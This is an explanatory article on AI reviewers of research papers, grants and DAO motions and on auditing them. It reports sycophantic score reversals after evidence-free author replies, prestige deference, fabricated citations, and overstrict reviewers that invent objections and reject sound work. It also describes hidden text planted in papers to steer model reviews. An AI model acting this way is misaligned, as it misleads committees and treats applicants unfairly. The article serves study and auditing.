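# Sycophantic approval and fabricated citations by AI reviewers, and how to detect them

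## What do AI reviewers do, and what is in a deliberation record?

An AI reviewer is a language model asked to assess a proposal and give a verdict, a score or both, with reasons. The proposal may be a research paper, a grant application, a code change or a motion before a vote. Organisers have turned to AI reviewers largely because people can no longer keep up with the reading. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as a year earlier, and needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them.

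A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It builds an answer one piece at a time. It learns the probabilities from a very large body of writing, and developers then usually train it further on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. This makes the answers more useful and courteous, but it rewards the model for the raters' approval, and raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct.

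### Papers, grants and votes

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) describes the 2026 AAAI conference as the largest deployment of AI reviewing so far. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance for errors in separate passes, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The organisers deliberately left out scores and recommendations. The AI reviews seem to have swayed few people. Of the committee members who answered a voluntary survey, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed.

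The "la Caixa" Foundation, a funder in Spain, uses an algorithm that picks out immature proposals before peer review and recommends their exclusion to a human overseer, according to Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, who work there. The news outlet Science|Business reported that the model screened out about one in six applications to one of the foundation's biomedical calls, and that two human reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair. Checking the exclusions makes sense for a first filter, because an unfair exclusion denies the applicant any chance of funding, while a weak application that gets through takes up some reviewing time.

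An AI reviewer's verdict can take effect directly in governance votes. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online body whose members vote on spending and rules, usually with voting power in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* announces software agents that vote Yes, No or Abstain on members' motions and give reasons. Each agent works from the organisation's constitution and other governance documents, and from a written "bias prompt" that tells it which priorities to favour. Blockful says its agents had already voted in ENS DAO, and that it planned five more for Arbitrum DAO, each with the voting power of a million tokens if the members agreed. Blockful is describing its own product, and its promise of "unbiased" voting seems inconsistent with its use of bias prompts.

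### How the reviews fit together

In the simplest arrangement, one model reads one proposal and writes one review. It may do this in a single pass or, as at AAAI, in many.

In a panel, several reviewers assess the same proposal and a chair, who may be a person or another model, merges their reviews into one recommendation. The reviewers may be different models, or copies of one model with different instructions, such as one for the statistics and another for the budget. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, suggests that several models could review interdisciplinary work, each from the standpoint of one discipline. If reviewers see one another's opinions before they commit to their own, they may all follow the first one, and the panel then provides only one independent opinion.

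In a third arrangement, the author answers the criticisms, and the reviewer then keeps or revises the score. Human reviewers at conferences have long worked this way, which lets authors correct misreadings and supply missing results. At AAAI, authors whose papers reached the second phase could answer the AI review along with the human ones before the committee decided. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a simpler version for journals, outlined by King and Worthington. The author submits a dossier containing the paper, an AI review generated from the journal's official instructions, and a response to that review, and an editor judges the dossier.

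### How many reviews do models write?

The official schemes are only part of the picture, because human reviewers also paste papers into chatbots. The best-known estimate concerns the 2026 round of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector over all the reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, gives the result: the detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. (Emi rounds the total to 70,000 reviews, but the percentage implies nearly 76,000.)

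This estimate comes from the company that sells the detector. As a check, the company ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in common use, and it wrongly labeled no human review as fully AI-generated. That is fairly good evidence that false positives are not widespread. The check does not measure how many AI-written reviews the software missed, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a commentary on the affair, mentions some apparent cases. The label also describes only a review's wording, so a reviewer who read the paper, reached a verdict and had a chatbot turn rough notes into prose might well end up in the same class as one who never opened the file. ICLR used detectors only to decide which reviews its chairs should look at, because of possible false positives.

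*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller figure for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, came from people who had used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers had added an instruction to each paper's file, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. This method catches only careless copying, and the organisers penalised only reviewers under the ban, so the 1% is a minimum for rule-breaking and does not contradict the 21%.

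### One proposal, several faults

Suppose a team asks a foundation for €200,000 to find out whether a balance-training app prevents falls among people over 75. The team will give the app to 60 volunteers, count their falls for a year and compare the total with the previous year's. There will be no control group. People tend to volunteer after a year with many falls, so they would probably fall less often the next year even without the app, and the study could not separate the app's effect from chance.

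An AI reviewer that approves this plan without mentioning the comparison group has missed a flaw. It may be unable to find the flaw, or its instructions may have told it to check other things, so the approval may have had nothing to do with what anyone wanted to hear.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what someone appears to want to hear, against what the evidence supports. Say that the reviewer does find the flaw and gives the plan 3 out of 10. The team's leader replies that she has run falls clinics for thirty years and is fully confident in the design, and the reviewer raises the score to 8. That is sycophantic approval: the approval follows from the wishes, status or insistence of a person or another reviewer and not from the merits of the proposal. It is also an evidence-free reversal, a change of verdict or score after a reply that contained no new evidence or argument. Had she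 offered to let half of the volunteers wait a year for the app, so that they could serve as a comparison group, the same rise would have been quite proper. A reply is not necessary for the fault, either. A line in the application about the board's warm support may do the same work, or two glowing reviews from the rest of the panel. What matters is whether the reviewer would have rejected the same plan without the pressure. (Sycophancy can also sink a good proposal, if the person in charge plainly hopes for a rejection.)

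Rubber-stamping means approving nearly everything, so that the verdict hardly depends on quality. Sycophancy can cause it, but so can a lax instruction or a pass mark set too low. Nobody can diagnose it from the falls study alone, because a single approval looks the same whether the reviewer approves half of all proposals or all of them. A more visible symptom is the concern-approval conflict, where a review states a serious objection, leaves it unresolved, and approves the proposal anyway: "Without a comparison group the study cannot answer its question. Recommendation: fund."

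A fabricated reference, often called a hallucinated citation, is a citation to a work that does not exist. The reviewer might defend the team's design by citing "Harlow and Venn (2019), Single-Group Trials in Fall Prevention", a paper invented for this example. Fabricated references can accompany correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, so a reviewer could reject the falls study for the right reason and still cite a nonexistent paper in support. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that the danger is greatest when a model must rely on its training and has no access to a reference database.

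### The deliberation record

A deliberation record stores a review's proposal, instructions, verdicts, reasons, replies, revisions and final decision. An auditor working months later has little other evidence, and each item can be lost in a different way.

The proposal in the record has to be the exact file that the model received, with its attachments, because a printout would not show hidden text. The hidden instructions at ICML worked on most of the models that the organisers tried, with success rates above 80%, and an author could use the same method to ask for a favourable review. Someone who read only the visible text could not then explain why the review was so favourable.

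The record also includes the instructions, meaning everything the model received besides the proposal: the criteria, the role it had to play, and any remark about the applicant. It includes the date and the model's name and version too, since a later version can produce a different review from the same words. In 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants after a staff member had run hundreds of grant descriptions through ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that, in the court case that followed, he testified that he had not defined the term for the model. A federal judge later blocked the cancellations. Without the wording of the question, a reader of the model's answers could not have known that it had been given no definition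 of DEI.

The verdicts should include every score from every reviewer, in order and with times. For a panel, the auditor also needs to know which opinions each reviewer had already seen. The reasons are the text of the reviews, including all references, and they are most useful when each judgement points to a passage in the proposal. *SAGE* (2026) presents a grant-review system that works this way. It breaks an assessment into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 single aspects, and ties the judgements to evidence that a person can inspect and correct. But a model's stated reasons are text generated by the same process that produced the verdict, and they may not be what led to that verdict.

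A deliberation record should keep replies and revisions together. In the falls study, the record shows that the reviewer changed its score without new evidence because it includes the original 3, the leader's letter and the revised 8. A system that overwrites old scores would leave only the 8. The record should also keep drafts. AAAI kept the logs and reports from all stages of its system, so Biswas and colleagues could trace what happened to planted flaws, which are known defects that an auditor puts into a proposal to see whether the reviewer finds them. Of 154 flaws that concerned a paper's significance, the significance stage caught 53%, but the final reviews named only 45%. Some objections were lost between the draft and the finished review, and if AAAI had kept only the finished reviews, the model would have appeared never to have found those flaws.

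The last item in the record is the final decision, with the name of whoever made it and any departure from the recommendation. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised an objection when the Estonian Research Council announced a plan to test AI evaluation of grant applications. She asked how anyone could meaningfully challenge a funding decision that an AI assessment had influenced. An applicant can hardly begin such a challenge without a full record, although the record does not settle the legal question.

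### Two rates

To judge a reviewer over many proposals, an auditor needs two numbers. The sound-approval rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer approves, and the flaw-rejection rate is the share of flawed proposals that it rejects. Statisticians know them as the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Take 100 invented proposals, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a serious flaw, and a reasonably careful reviewer:

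| | Sound proposals | Flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 10 |
| Rejected | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The sound-approval rate is 80% (48 of 60 sound proposals approved), and the flaw-rejection rate is 75% (30 of 40 flawed proposals rejected). A reviewer that approves everything would get 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and one that rejects everything would get the reverse.

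This may not show up in a single accuracy figure. If 90 of the 100 proposals were sound, the reviewer who approves everything would be right 90 times, and the careful one, with the same two rates as before, only about 80 times. The sum of the two rates is a better guide. A reviewer who approves a fixed share of proposals at random will average a sum of 100%, whatever the share. At 70%, for example, they will on average approve 70% of the sound proposals and reject 30% of the flawed ones. The careful reviewer's sum is 155%.

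An auditor can also use the rates to detect sycophancy by computing them before and after authors reply to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer rejects 30 of 40 flawed proposals. The authors all object confidently but give no new evidence or arguments, and the reviewer reverses 12 of the rejections. Its flaw-rejection rate drops from 75% to 45%, though no proposal has changed.

Measuring a flaw-rejection rate requires knowing which proposals are flawed, and past human verdicts are a poor guide. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average agreement between journal reviewers of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For grants, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals. UKRI, the British public research funder, plans to begin its work on AI assessment with a retrospective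 trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the original decisions. Such a trial can measure how often a model agrees with earlier panels, but it can't provide a flaw-rejection rate unless someone separately establishes which applications had flaws.

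## What does sycophantic approval look like in a review?

If the flaw-rejection rate drops after authors reply, an auditor knows that something went wrong but has to read the individual reviews to find out what. A reviewer may give in to an author who insists, be lenient with one from a prestigious institution, praise any revision, surround a serious objection with compliments, or state the objection plainly and approve the paper anyway. On a panel, it may also give in to the other reviewers. Researchers have measured some of these forms much better than others.

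### Yielding to an insistent author

In the record of the falls study, the plan without a comparison group, an evidence-free reversal might read like this:

A reviewer might first write that the study can't answer its question because it has no comparison group, and give it a score of 3. After the applicant replies, the reviewer writes that she has convincingly defended her design and raises the score to 8.

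*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophantic approval most directly. The researchers took 100 papers submitted to the 2025 ICLR conference, 25 that were rejected and 25 from each level of acceptance, which in rising order of distinction are poster, spotlight and oral presentation. They removed anything that could identify the authors and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 each review every paper and score it from 0 to 10. A program then answered each review with a confident reply that contradicted the criticisms but offered no new evidence, and the model scored the paper again.

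Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by an average of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48), and GPT 5.1 by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). No score fell. The rise was about as large for oral presentations as for rejected papers. Wang and colleagues write in their text that 81% of papers received a higher score, but in a figure caption they report increases in 89% of cases. They don't explain the difference, though they may have counted papers in one place and individual reviews in the other.

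The more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues compared the second score only with the first. They report no control in which the model rescored the paper after a neutral request, and none in which the author's reply was good.

Without a neutral request for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the author's confidence. Chance differences between two readings would have lowered some scores, and none fell, so something else was raising them, possibly just being asked again. For example, if a neutral request had raised Gemini's scores by 0.3, the confident reply would account for only 0.12 of the 0.42 rise. A reviewer whose scores rise whenever it is asked again is unreliable but not sycophantic, and the remedy would be different.

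*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which just asking models "are you sure?" flipped 46% of their classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, although the question contains no opinion to agree with. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, rewriting papers' claims in bolder language lowered the scores slightly, by 0.10 with Gemini 2.5 and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. This suggests that confident wording doesn't always raise the scores these models give.

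*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows how to build the missing control. The tester replays the model's first answer word for word, adds one line of pressure and asks for a new answer. The control omits only the line of pressure, so the difference between the two results is the effect of the pressure.

The lack of a good reply also means that the published figures can't show whether the reviewer weighs replies or raises its score regardless of what they say. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes an experiment with replies that contain a complete chain of reasoning, part of one, or only a contrary answer. An auditor could do something similar with the falls study by writing two letters, one that only insists and one that offers to make half of the volunteers wait a year for the app. A reviewer that adds half a point for the first letter and four points for the second is a little lenient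 but can tell them apart. If it adds half a point for each, it isn't weighing the replies at all.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and an objection may lead a model to notice one. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed and comes from general tests of sycophancy, not from reviews. In *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, but neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected answers that were wrong to begin with. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can reason before they answer again, self-correction becomes the larger effect. It recommends reporting the rate of corrections alongside the rate of surrenders. That seems right for reviews too, because otherwise a reviewer that withdraws a mistaken objection looks as weak as one that withdraws a sound one.

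It is also hard to say how much harm half a point does. If the pass mark is 6, half a point is enough to pass a paper at 5.7 but not one at 3, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many papers would have passed because of it. For a rough comparison, *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that the overall score changed after the authors' reply in 29.7% of the reviews in a peer-review dataset, mostly by half a point. That is far below 81%, but the replies in that dataset were real, some presumably deserved a change, and the 29.7% includes decreases as well as increases.

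### Deferring to a prestigious author

A reviewer can also defer to an author who has not said a word, simply because of a name or an address in the file. The two entries here come from separate invented reviews of the same plan:

When a paper names no institution, an AI reviewer might call the missing comparison group "a serious weakness" and score the paper 4. If the same paper names a famous institute, the reviewer might write that "a team of this calibre will surely handle the comparison well" and score it 7.

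Wang and colleagues tested this with the same 100 papers. They left each paper unchanged but added one sentence to the model's instructions, attributing the paper to either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution. The prestigious label raised scores by 0.21 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.29 with GPT 5.1, or 0.25 on average. The lesser-known label lowered them by 0.85 and 0.59, or 0.72 on average, with 88% of the papers scoring lower. The same paper's score could therefore differ by roughly one point out of ten depending on the label.

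This experiment is more convincing than the one with replies because the two labels act as controls for each other. An upward drift on a second reading could not explain why scores rose under one label and fell under the other.

Wang and colleagues write that the penalty was more than four times the bonus, but their averages give a ratio of just under three. Only Gemini's figures give a ratio of four, and with GPT 5.1 the penalty was about twice the bonus. The figure caption also uses different labels, "flagship laboratory" and "small team". If the models saw those labels, they may have inferred something about the authors' resources, as well as their reputation, from "small team".

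Most of the effect was therefore unfair harshness towards unknown authors, not approval. An auditor who looks only for undeserved passes would miss it.

A funder may ask grant reviewers to consider the applicant's track record, in which case a better score for an experienced team can be proper. The approval becomes sycophantic when the reviewer uses the team's reputation to dismiss an objection that reputation can't resolve. For example, thirty years of running falls clinics may be a good reason to believe that the team will recruit 60 volunteers, but that experience doesn't make up for a missing comparison group.

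### Praising any revision

Conferences, journals and funders often ask authors to revise and resubmit, and a reviewer may treat the revision as an improvement whatever it contains. Suppose that the falls team rewrites its introduction and changes nothing else:

> *First version:* The study has no comparison group. Score: 4.
>
> *Revised version:* The authors have responded thoughtfully and the plan is much stronger. Score: 7.

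Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated several rounds of a conference in which language models wrote some of the papers and did all of the reviewing. The main reviewer was DeepSeek-R1. Another DeepSeek model used the reviews' suggestions to revise papers that averaged below the pass mark of 6 out of 10. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by a model, and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers written by people.

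Some of this rise in scores was deserved. For the 22 model-written papers, the researchers set aside 56 criticisms that rewriting could not address, such as requests for new experiments. They judged that the revisions had improved on 81 of the remaining 174, or 47%. (The counts in their appendix leave 194 remaining criticisms, which would make it 42%.) They take this as support for the higher scores, but it also means that more than half of the problems that editing might have fixed did not improve.

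A simpler reason to distrust the rise in scores is that Li and colleagues chose papers for revision because they had scored low, and a low score is partly bad luck. Many of those papers would probably have scored higher on a second reading without revision, just as people who volunteer for a study after a bad year of falls tend to fall less the next year. The account of the experiment mentions no comparison group of papers resubmitted unchanged, which is the same gap as in the invented study of falls.

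The appendix contains a partial check. Li and colleagues gave originals and revisions to three further models, whose scores had played no part in the choice of papers:

| Reviewer | Original | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (chose the papers) | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

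The gains shrink or vanish with the other models, as they would if luck in the selection had produced part of the original rise. The models may also grade differently. The reviewers did not reward every revision, since 5% of the human papers were still below the pass mark after five rounds.

Experiments on style provide better evidence that models reward changes without substance. When Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that automated rewriting with superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. But preferring polished prose isn't sycophancy, since a reviewer can do so without trying to please an author. To tell the two apart, an auditor could resubmit an unchanged proposal both with and without a note claiming that the authors had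 revised it in response to the review. If the score rose more with the note, the reviewer would be rewarding the claim of a revision.

### Softening the tone and keeping the facts

A reviewer under pressure may leave its conclusion alone and change only the wording around it:

In response to a neutral request, an AI reviewer might write, "Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the app's effect from chance." If the request mentions that the board loves the plan, the reviewer might instead write, "This is an inspiring and timely plan! One small point: without a comparison group, it can't separate the app's effect from chance."

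Both contain the same facts, and a careful reader would learn of the flaw from either. But a hurried committee member might well read "one small point" and move on.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tried to measure the two kinds of change separately. They gave an unnamed model a summary of statistical results and asked it to explain what the data showed, which is a different task from reviewing. The four sets of results were a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation (a confound), a convincing finding of no effect, and a finding of no effect from a sample too small to settle the matter. They paired each set with each of four instructions. One was neutral, one asked for honesty, one told the model to be brutally critical, and one told it to search for anything that might make the results look important. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total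 of 480 answers.

A second model, which had the correct interpretation in front of it, then marked whether each answer's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the facts warranted. These are the results for the two slanted instructions:

| Results | Critical: wrong conclusion | Critical: slanted tone | Favourable: wrong conclusion | Favourable: slanted tone |
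|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| Convincing null | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Sample too small | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Under the neutral instruction, hardly any answers had either fault.

The second judgement was meant to catch changes of tone alone, but the marking model scored tone and conclusions independently, and many answers were marked for both faults. The clearest evidence that a model can slant its tone while keeping the facts right therefore comes from the rows where the conclusions stayed correct. With the confounded results, the critical instruction slanted the tone of 83% of answers without producing any wrong conclusions. With the convincing null, the favourable instruction slanted the tone of 90%, again with no wrong conclusions.

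Balani and Panda say that wrong conclusions were concentrated in two combinations, the 97% and the 100% in the table, but by their own figures those two account for only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions. Most of the rest come from the 70% combination. The 100% combination is also an odd example of sycophancy, because the user wanted good news and most of the answers overstated the case in the other direction, treating an inconclusive result as good evidence of no effect.

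Much of the change in tone may not have been sycophancy either. A model told to be "as brutally critical as possible" is following instructions when it writes harshly, and a foundation that tells its reviewer to be encouraging will get encouraging reviews for the same reason. The wrong conclusions are more worrying, because no instruction asked for a false statement. The 97% figure in particular resembles the case of a reviewer that gives a good proposal a bad review because the person in charge seems to hope for a rejection.

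The confounded results may not be reassuring for the falls study, because the summary had already included the test that exposed the confound. No instruction led the model to overlook the problem, but a reviewer of a proposal usually has to find it unaided.

### Where experts disagree about the term

People disagree about whether a softened review is sycophantic. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and surveyed 106 researchers who had published on it or on closely related topics. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each expert rated 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect. The reliability of the average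 across all the experts was 0.96, so the group ranked the behaviours in a clear order even though individual experts disagreed about which ones were sycophantic.

Ye and colleagues sort the behaviours by two distinctions. The first is whether a model favours the user's position, such as a claim or an opinion, or flatters the user as a person. The second is whether it does so openly or by subtler means, such as tone and omission. Favouring a position got similar average ratings whether it was open (1.13) or subtle (1.20). Open flattery of the person averaged 1.15, with unwarranted praise reaching 1.74, but subtle flattery averaged only 0.14, which is close to neutral. Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects got the highest rating of all.

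Yielding to an insistent author is thus the least disputed form of sycophantic approval, provided that the first verdict was right. Softened criticism is the hardest to classify. If the reviewer of the falls study did not mention that it lacked a comparison group, in order to support the applicant's claim that the design is sound, this would be selective evidence, which the experts recognise as sycophancy. The same omission made to spare her feelings would belong with the behaviours that they rated near neutral. An auditor who has only the text cannot tell which happened, because the review would be identical in both cases.

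Deference to prestige has received even less study. Ye and colleagues found that only one of the 70 papers dealt with models lowering their standards or deferring because of assumptions about a user's competence or status. Some would not call this deference sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift of the answer towards that cue, and a loss of quality by the standards the answer should meet. A sentence in the instructions about a world-leading lab is a kind of cue, but it doesn't express a wish, and the person using the reviewer may have no connection with the lab.

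How sycophancy is defined affects which models appear sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which tests how far models protect a user's self-image, ranks Gemini as the least. A funder buying an AI reviewer can learn little from its result on one of these tests about how it would do on the other, so it helps to ask which behaviour the seller measured.

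### Objecting and approving all the same

Soft wording does limited damage as long as the verdict follows from the facts. In a concern-approval conflict, it doesn't:

> *Main weakness:* The design can't rule out chance as the cause of any drop in falls.
>
> *Recommendation:* Fund as submitted.

A recommendation of "Fund, provided that half of the volunteers wait a year for the app" is consistent, because the condition deals with the problem. A review that explains why a weakness is too small to matter is also consistent.

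*BadScientist* (2025) reports that AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. This conflict alone doesn't establish sycophancy. The score may reflect a tendency to please the author, but the model may also score generously by default, or generate its list of weaknesses and its score with little connection between them. An auditor can find the conflict in a single review, but needs a second review of the same paper, without pressure to approve it, to find out whether pressure caused the conflict.

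A sample review in the appendix of Li and colleagues' paper shows how a reviewer's text and score can contradict each other. Three AI reviewers gave a paper on fairness 6, 4 and 5 out of 10. The simulated authors replied mostly with promises of more detail, more datasets and further experiments in future work. Two reviewers kept their scores, and both noted that the improvements were still only plans. The remaining reviewer wrote that the reply had not fully addressed the paper's core limitations, "leading to a reduction in the overall rating", but raised its score from 4 to 5. Someone who read only its text would think it had become stricter, when the higher score suggests it had given way. The error did no harm, because the paper still failed with an average of 5.14, and a single sample can't tell us how common such errors are.

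## Are AI reviewers too lenient in general?

An AI reviewer can be too lenient even when nobody pressures it. Researchers have tested for this in two ways. Some give a model work whose faults they know and count how often it approves bad work or rejects good work. Others compare a model's scores with human reviewers' scores for the same papers. Researchers have found both lenient and harsh AI reviewers with each method, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used in several of the studies, has been both.

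### Work with known faults

The starkest figures for leniency come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent more than 200 hours labelling all the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Measured against those labels, most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

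The two rates add up to about 120%, not far above the 100% of a judge who approves at random. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model. (Jain and colleagues also propose two remedies, a veto for a minority of judges and a statistical correction.)

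The models judged comments on short programs, not proposals, and a wrong comment from a fluent model can be hard to spot. Jain and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the result holds elsewhere.

AI reviewers can also be too strict, even when judging code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one, and asked them to judge whether each program met the stated requirement without running it. On HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73.2% when the prompt also told it to explain and repair any fault.

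| Judge and task | Sound work approved | Flawed work rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models, feedback on programs | above 96% | below 25% | about 120% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback on programs | 83.8% | 53.5% | 137% |
| GPT-4o, programs, yes or no only | 73.8% | 97.6% | 171% |
| GPT-4o, programs, with explanation and repair | 26.8% | 100% | 127% |

With the longer prompt, the model caught slightly more faults but rejected nearly half the correct programs. Many of the objections were made up. Of the 4,190 wrong rejections that Jin and Chen classified, 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would make it fail, and 14% faulted the program for breaking a requirement that nobody had stated. Among the other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash became only slightly stricter with the longer prompt, and Mistral Small accepted 40% of the faulty programs in one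 collection when it had to answer only yes or no.

GPT-4o was also one of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges, so the choice of models can't be the only reason the two studies differ. Finding a bug in a short program is a different task from judging whether someone else's comment on a program is right, and the models also had to answer different questions in the two studies.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026), a preprint on medical research methods, is closer to proposal review. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on ten excerpts from the methods of clinical studies, each with one major flaw, and ten matching excerpts without the flaw. Across 4,200 responses, the study varied the wording of the request and the user's claimed expertise. The models endorsed a flawed excerpt in only 3 of 2,100 responses. But Anthropic's model recommended major revision of the sound excerpts in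 14.5% of its responses, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%. These rates were higher in the companies' consumer chat products than in their APIs.

The 3 in 2,100 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the responses covered only ten flaws, with 210 responses for each. A response also counted as a success whenever the model withheld its endorsement, even if it hadn't noticed the flaw, so a model that objected to everything would have a perfect record. Still, the experiment found almost no false reassurance where its designers had expected it. Users who stressed their confidence or authority got more needless demands for revision, although the overall effect of wording was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the experiment in which Wang and colleagues raised scores with confident replies, because there the model had already stated its criticisms and the author was disputing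 them.

### Scores set beside human scores

Most comparisons with human reviewers draw on OpenReview, a website where several AI conferences publish papers with their reviews and scores. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, used it to test nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They report that the models' scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.15 and were 3 to 5 points too high out of 10. The models also rated their own confidence at 8 to 9 out of 10, however far off their scores were.

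The leniency is real, but "3 to 5 points" looks too large. When the models read whole papers, their average error in either direction was between 2.1 and 3.4 points, and a model's average excess can't be larger than its average error. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by 1 point or less on papers rated 7 or higher. A model that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern, so the small errors on good papers don't show that the models recognise them. Akella and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to sycophancy, but nobody in the experiment had told the models what they hoped to hear, so "leniency" is the safer word.

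A model whose scores have a correlation of 0.15 with human scores may be not much worse at predicting them than another human is. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared human reviewers' ratings of 36,464 submissions to the 2027 ICLR conference and found that one reviewer's rating had a correlation of just 0.20 with the average of the other two. The papers and scales differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Akella and colleagues' models differ more clearly from human reviewers in how high they score papers.

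*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found similar inflation with papers from the 2026 ICLR conference. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, found the opposite. They took 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference, and in most cases the human scores were higher than those of the three models they tried:

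| Papers | Human average | AI averages |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 4.3 | GPT-5 6.8, Llama 7.9, Qwen 7.9 |
| ICLR 2021–2024 | 5.7 | GPT-4o mini 5.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash 4.4, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.5 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2024 | 5.4 | GPT-4o mini 5.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash 4.9, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.9 |

Bonifazi and colleagues also report that the models' scores clustered near their mean and did not clearly separate accepted from rejected papers. In 15 of 24 comparisons, a model's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly, though with only 25 papers in each group, a comparison could easily miss a modest difference. The human scores differed significantly every time, but the test favors them because the conferences had used them to decide which papers to accept. The clustering is clear at ICLR. At NeurIPS, both Gemini models' scores varied slightly more than the human averages, although averaging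 several reviewers' scores narrows the human spread.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers told the models to do. Bonifazi and colleagues told theirs to review rigorously, keep to the conference's usual acceptance rate, and reject outright any paper that was unsound, badly presented or unoriginal. Half of the papers in their sample had been accepted, whereas ICLR accepts only about three in ten, so the human scores were higher than usual. A model told to keep to the usual rate would look harsh beside them. One of the prompts in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tells the model to choose the lower score when in doubt between two. A study that used only that prompt would probably find less leniency than one that asked for a plain review.

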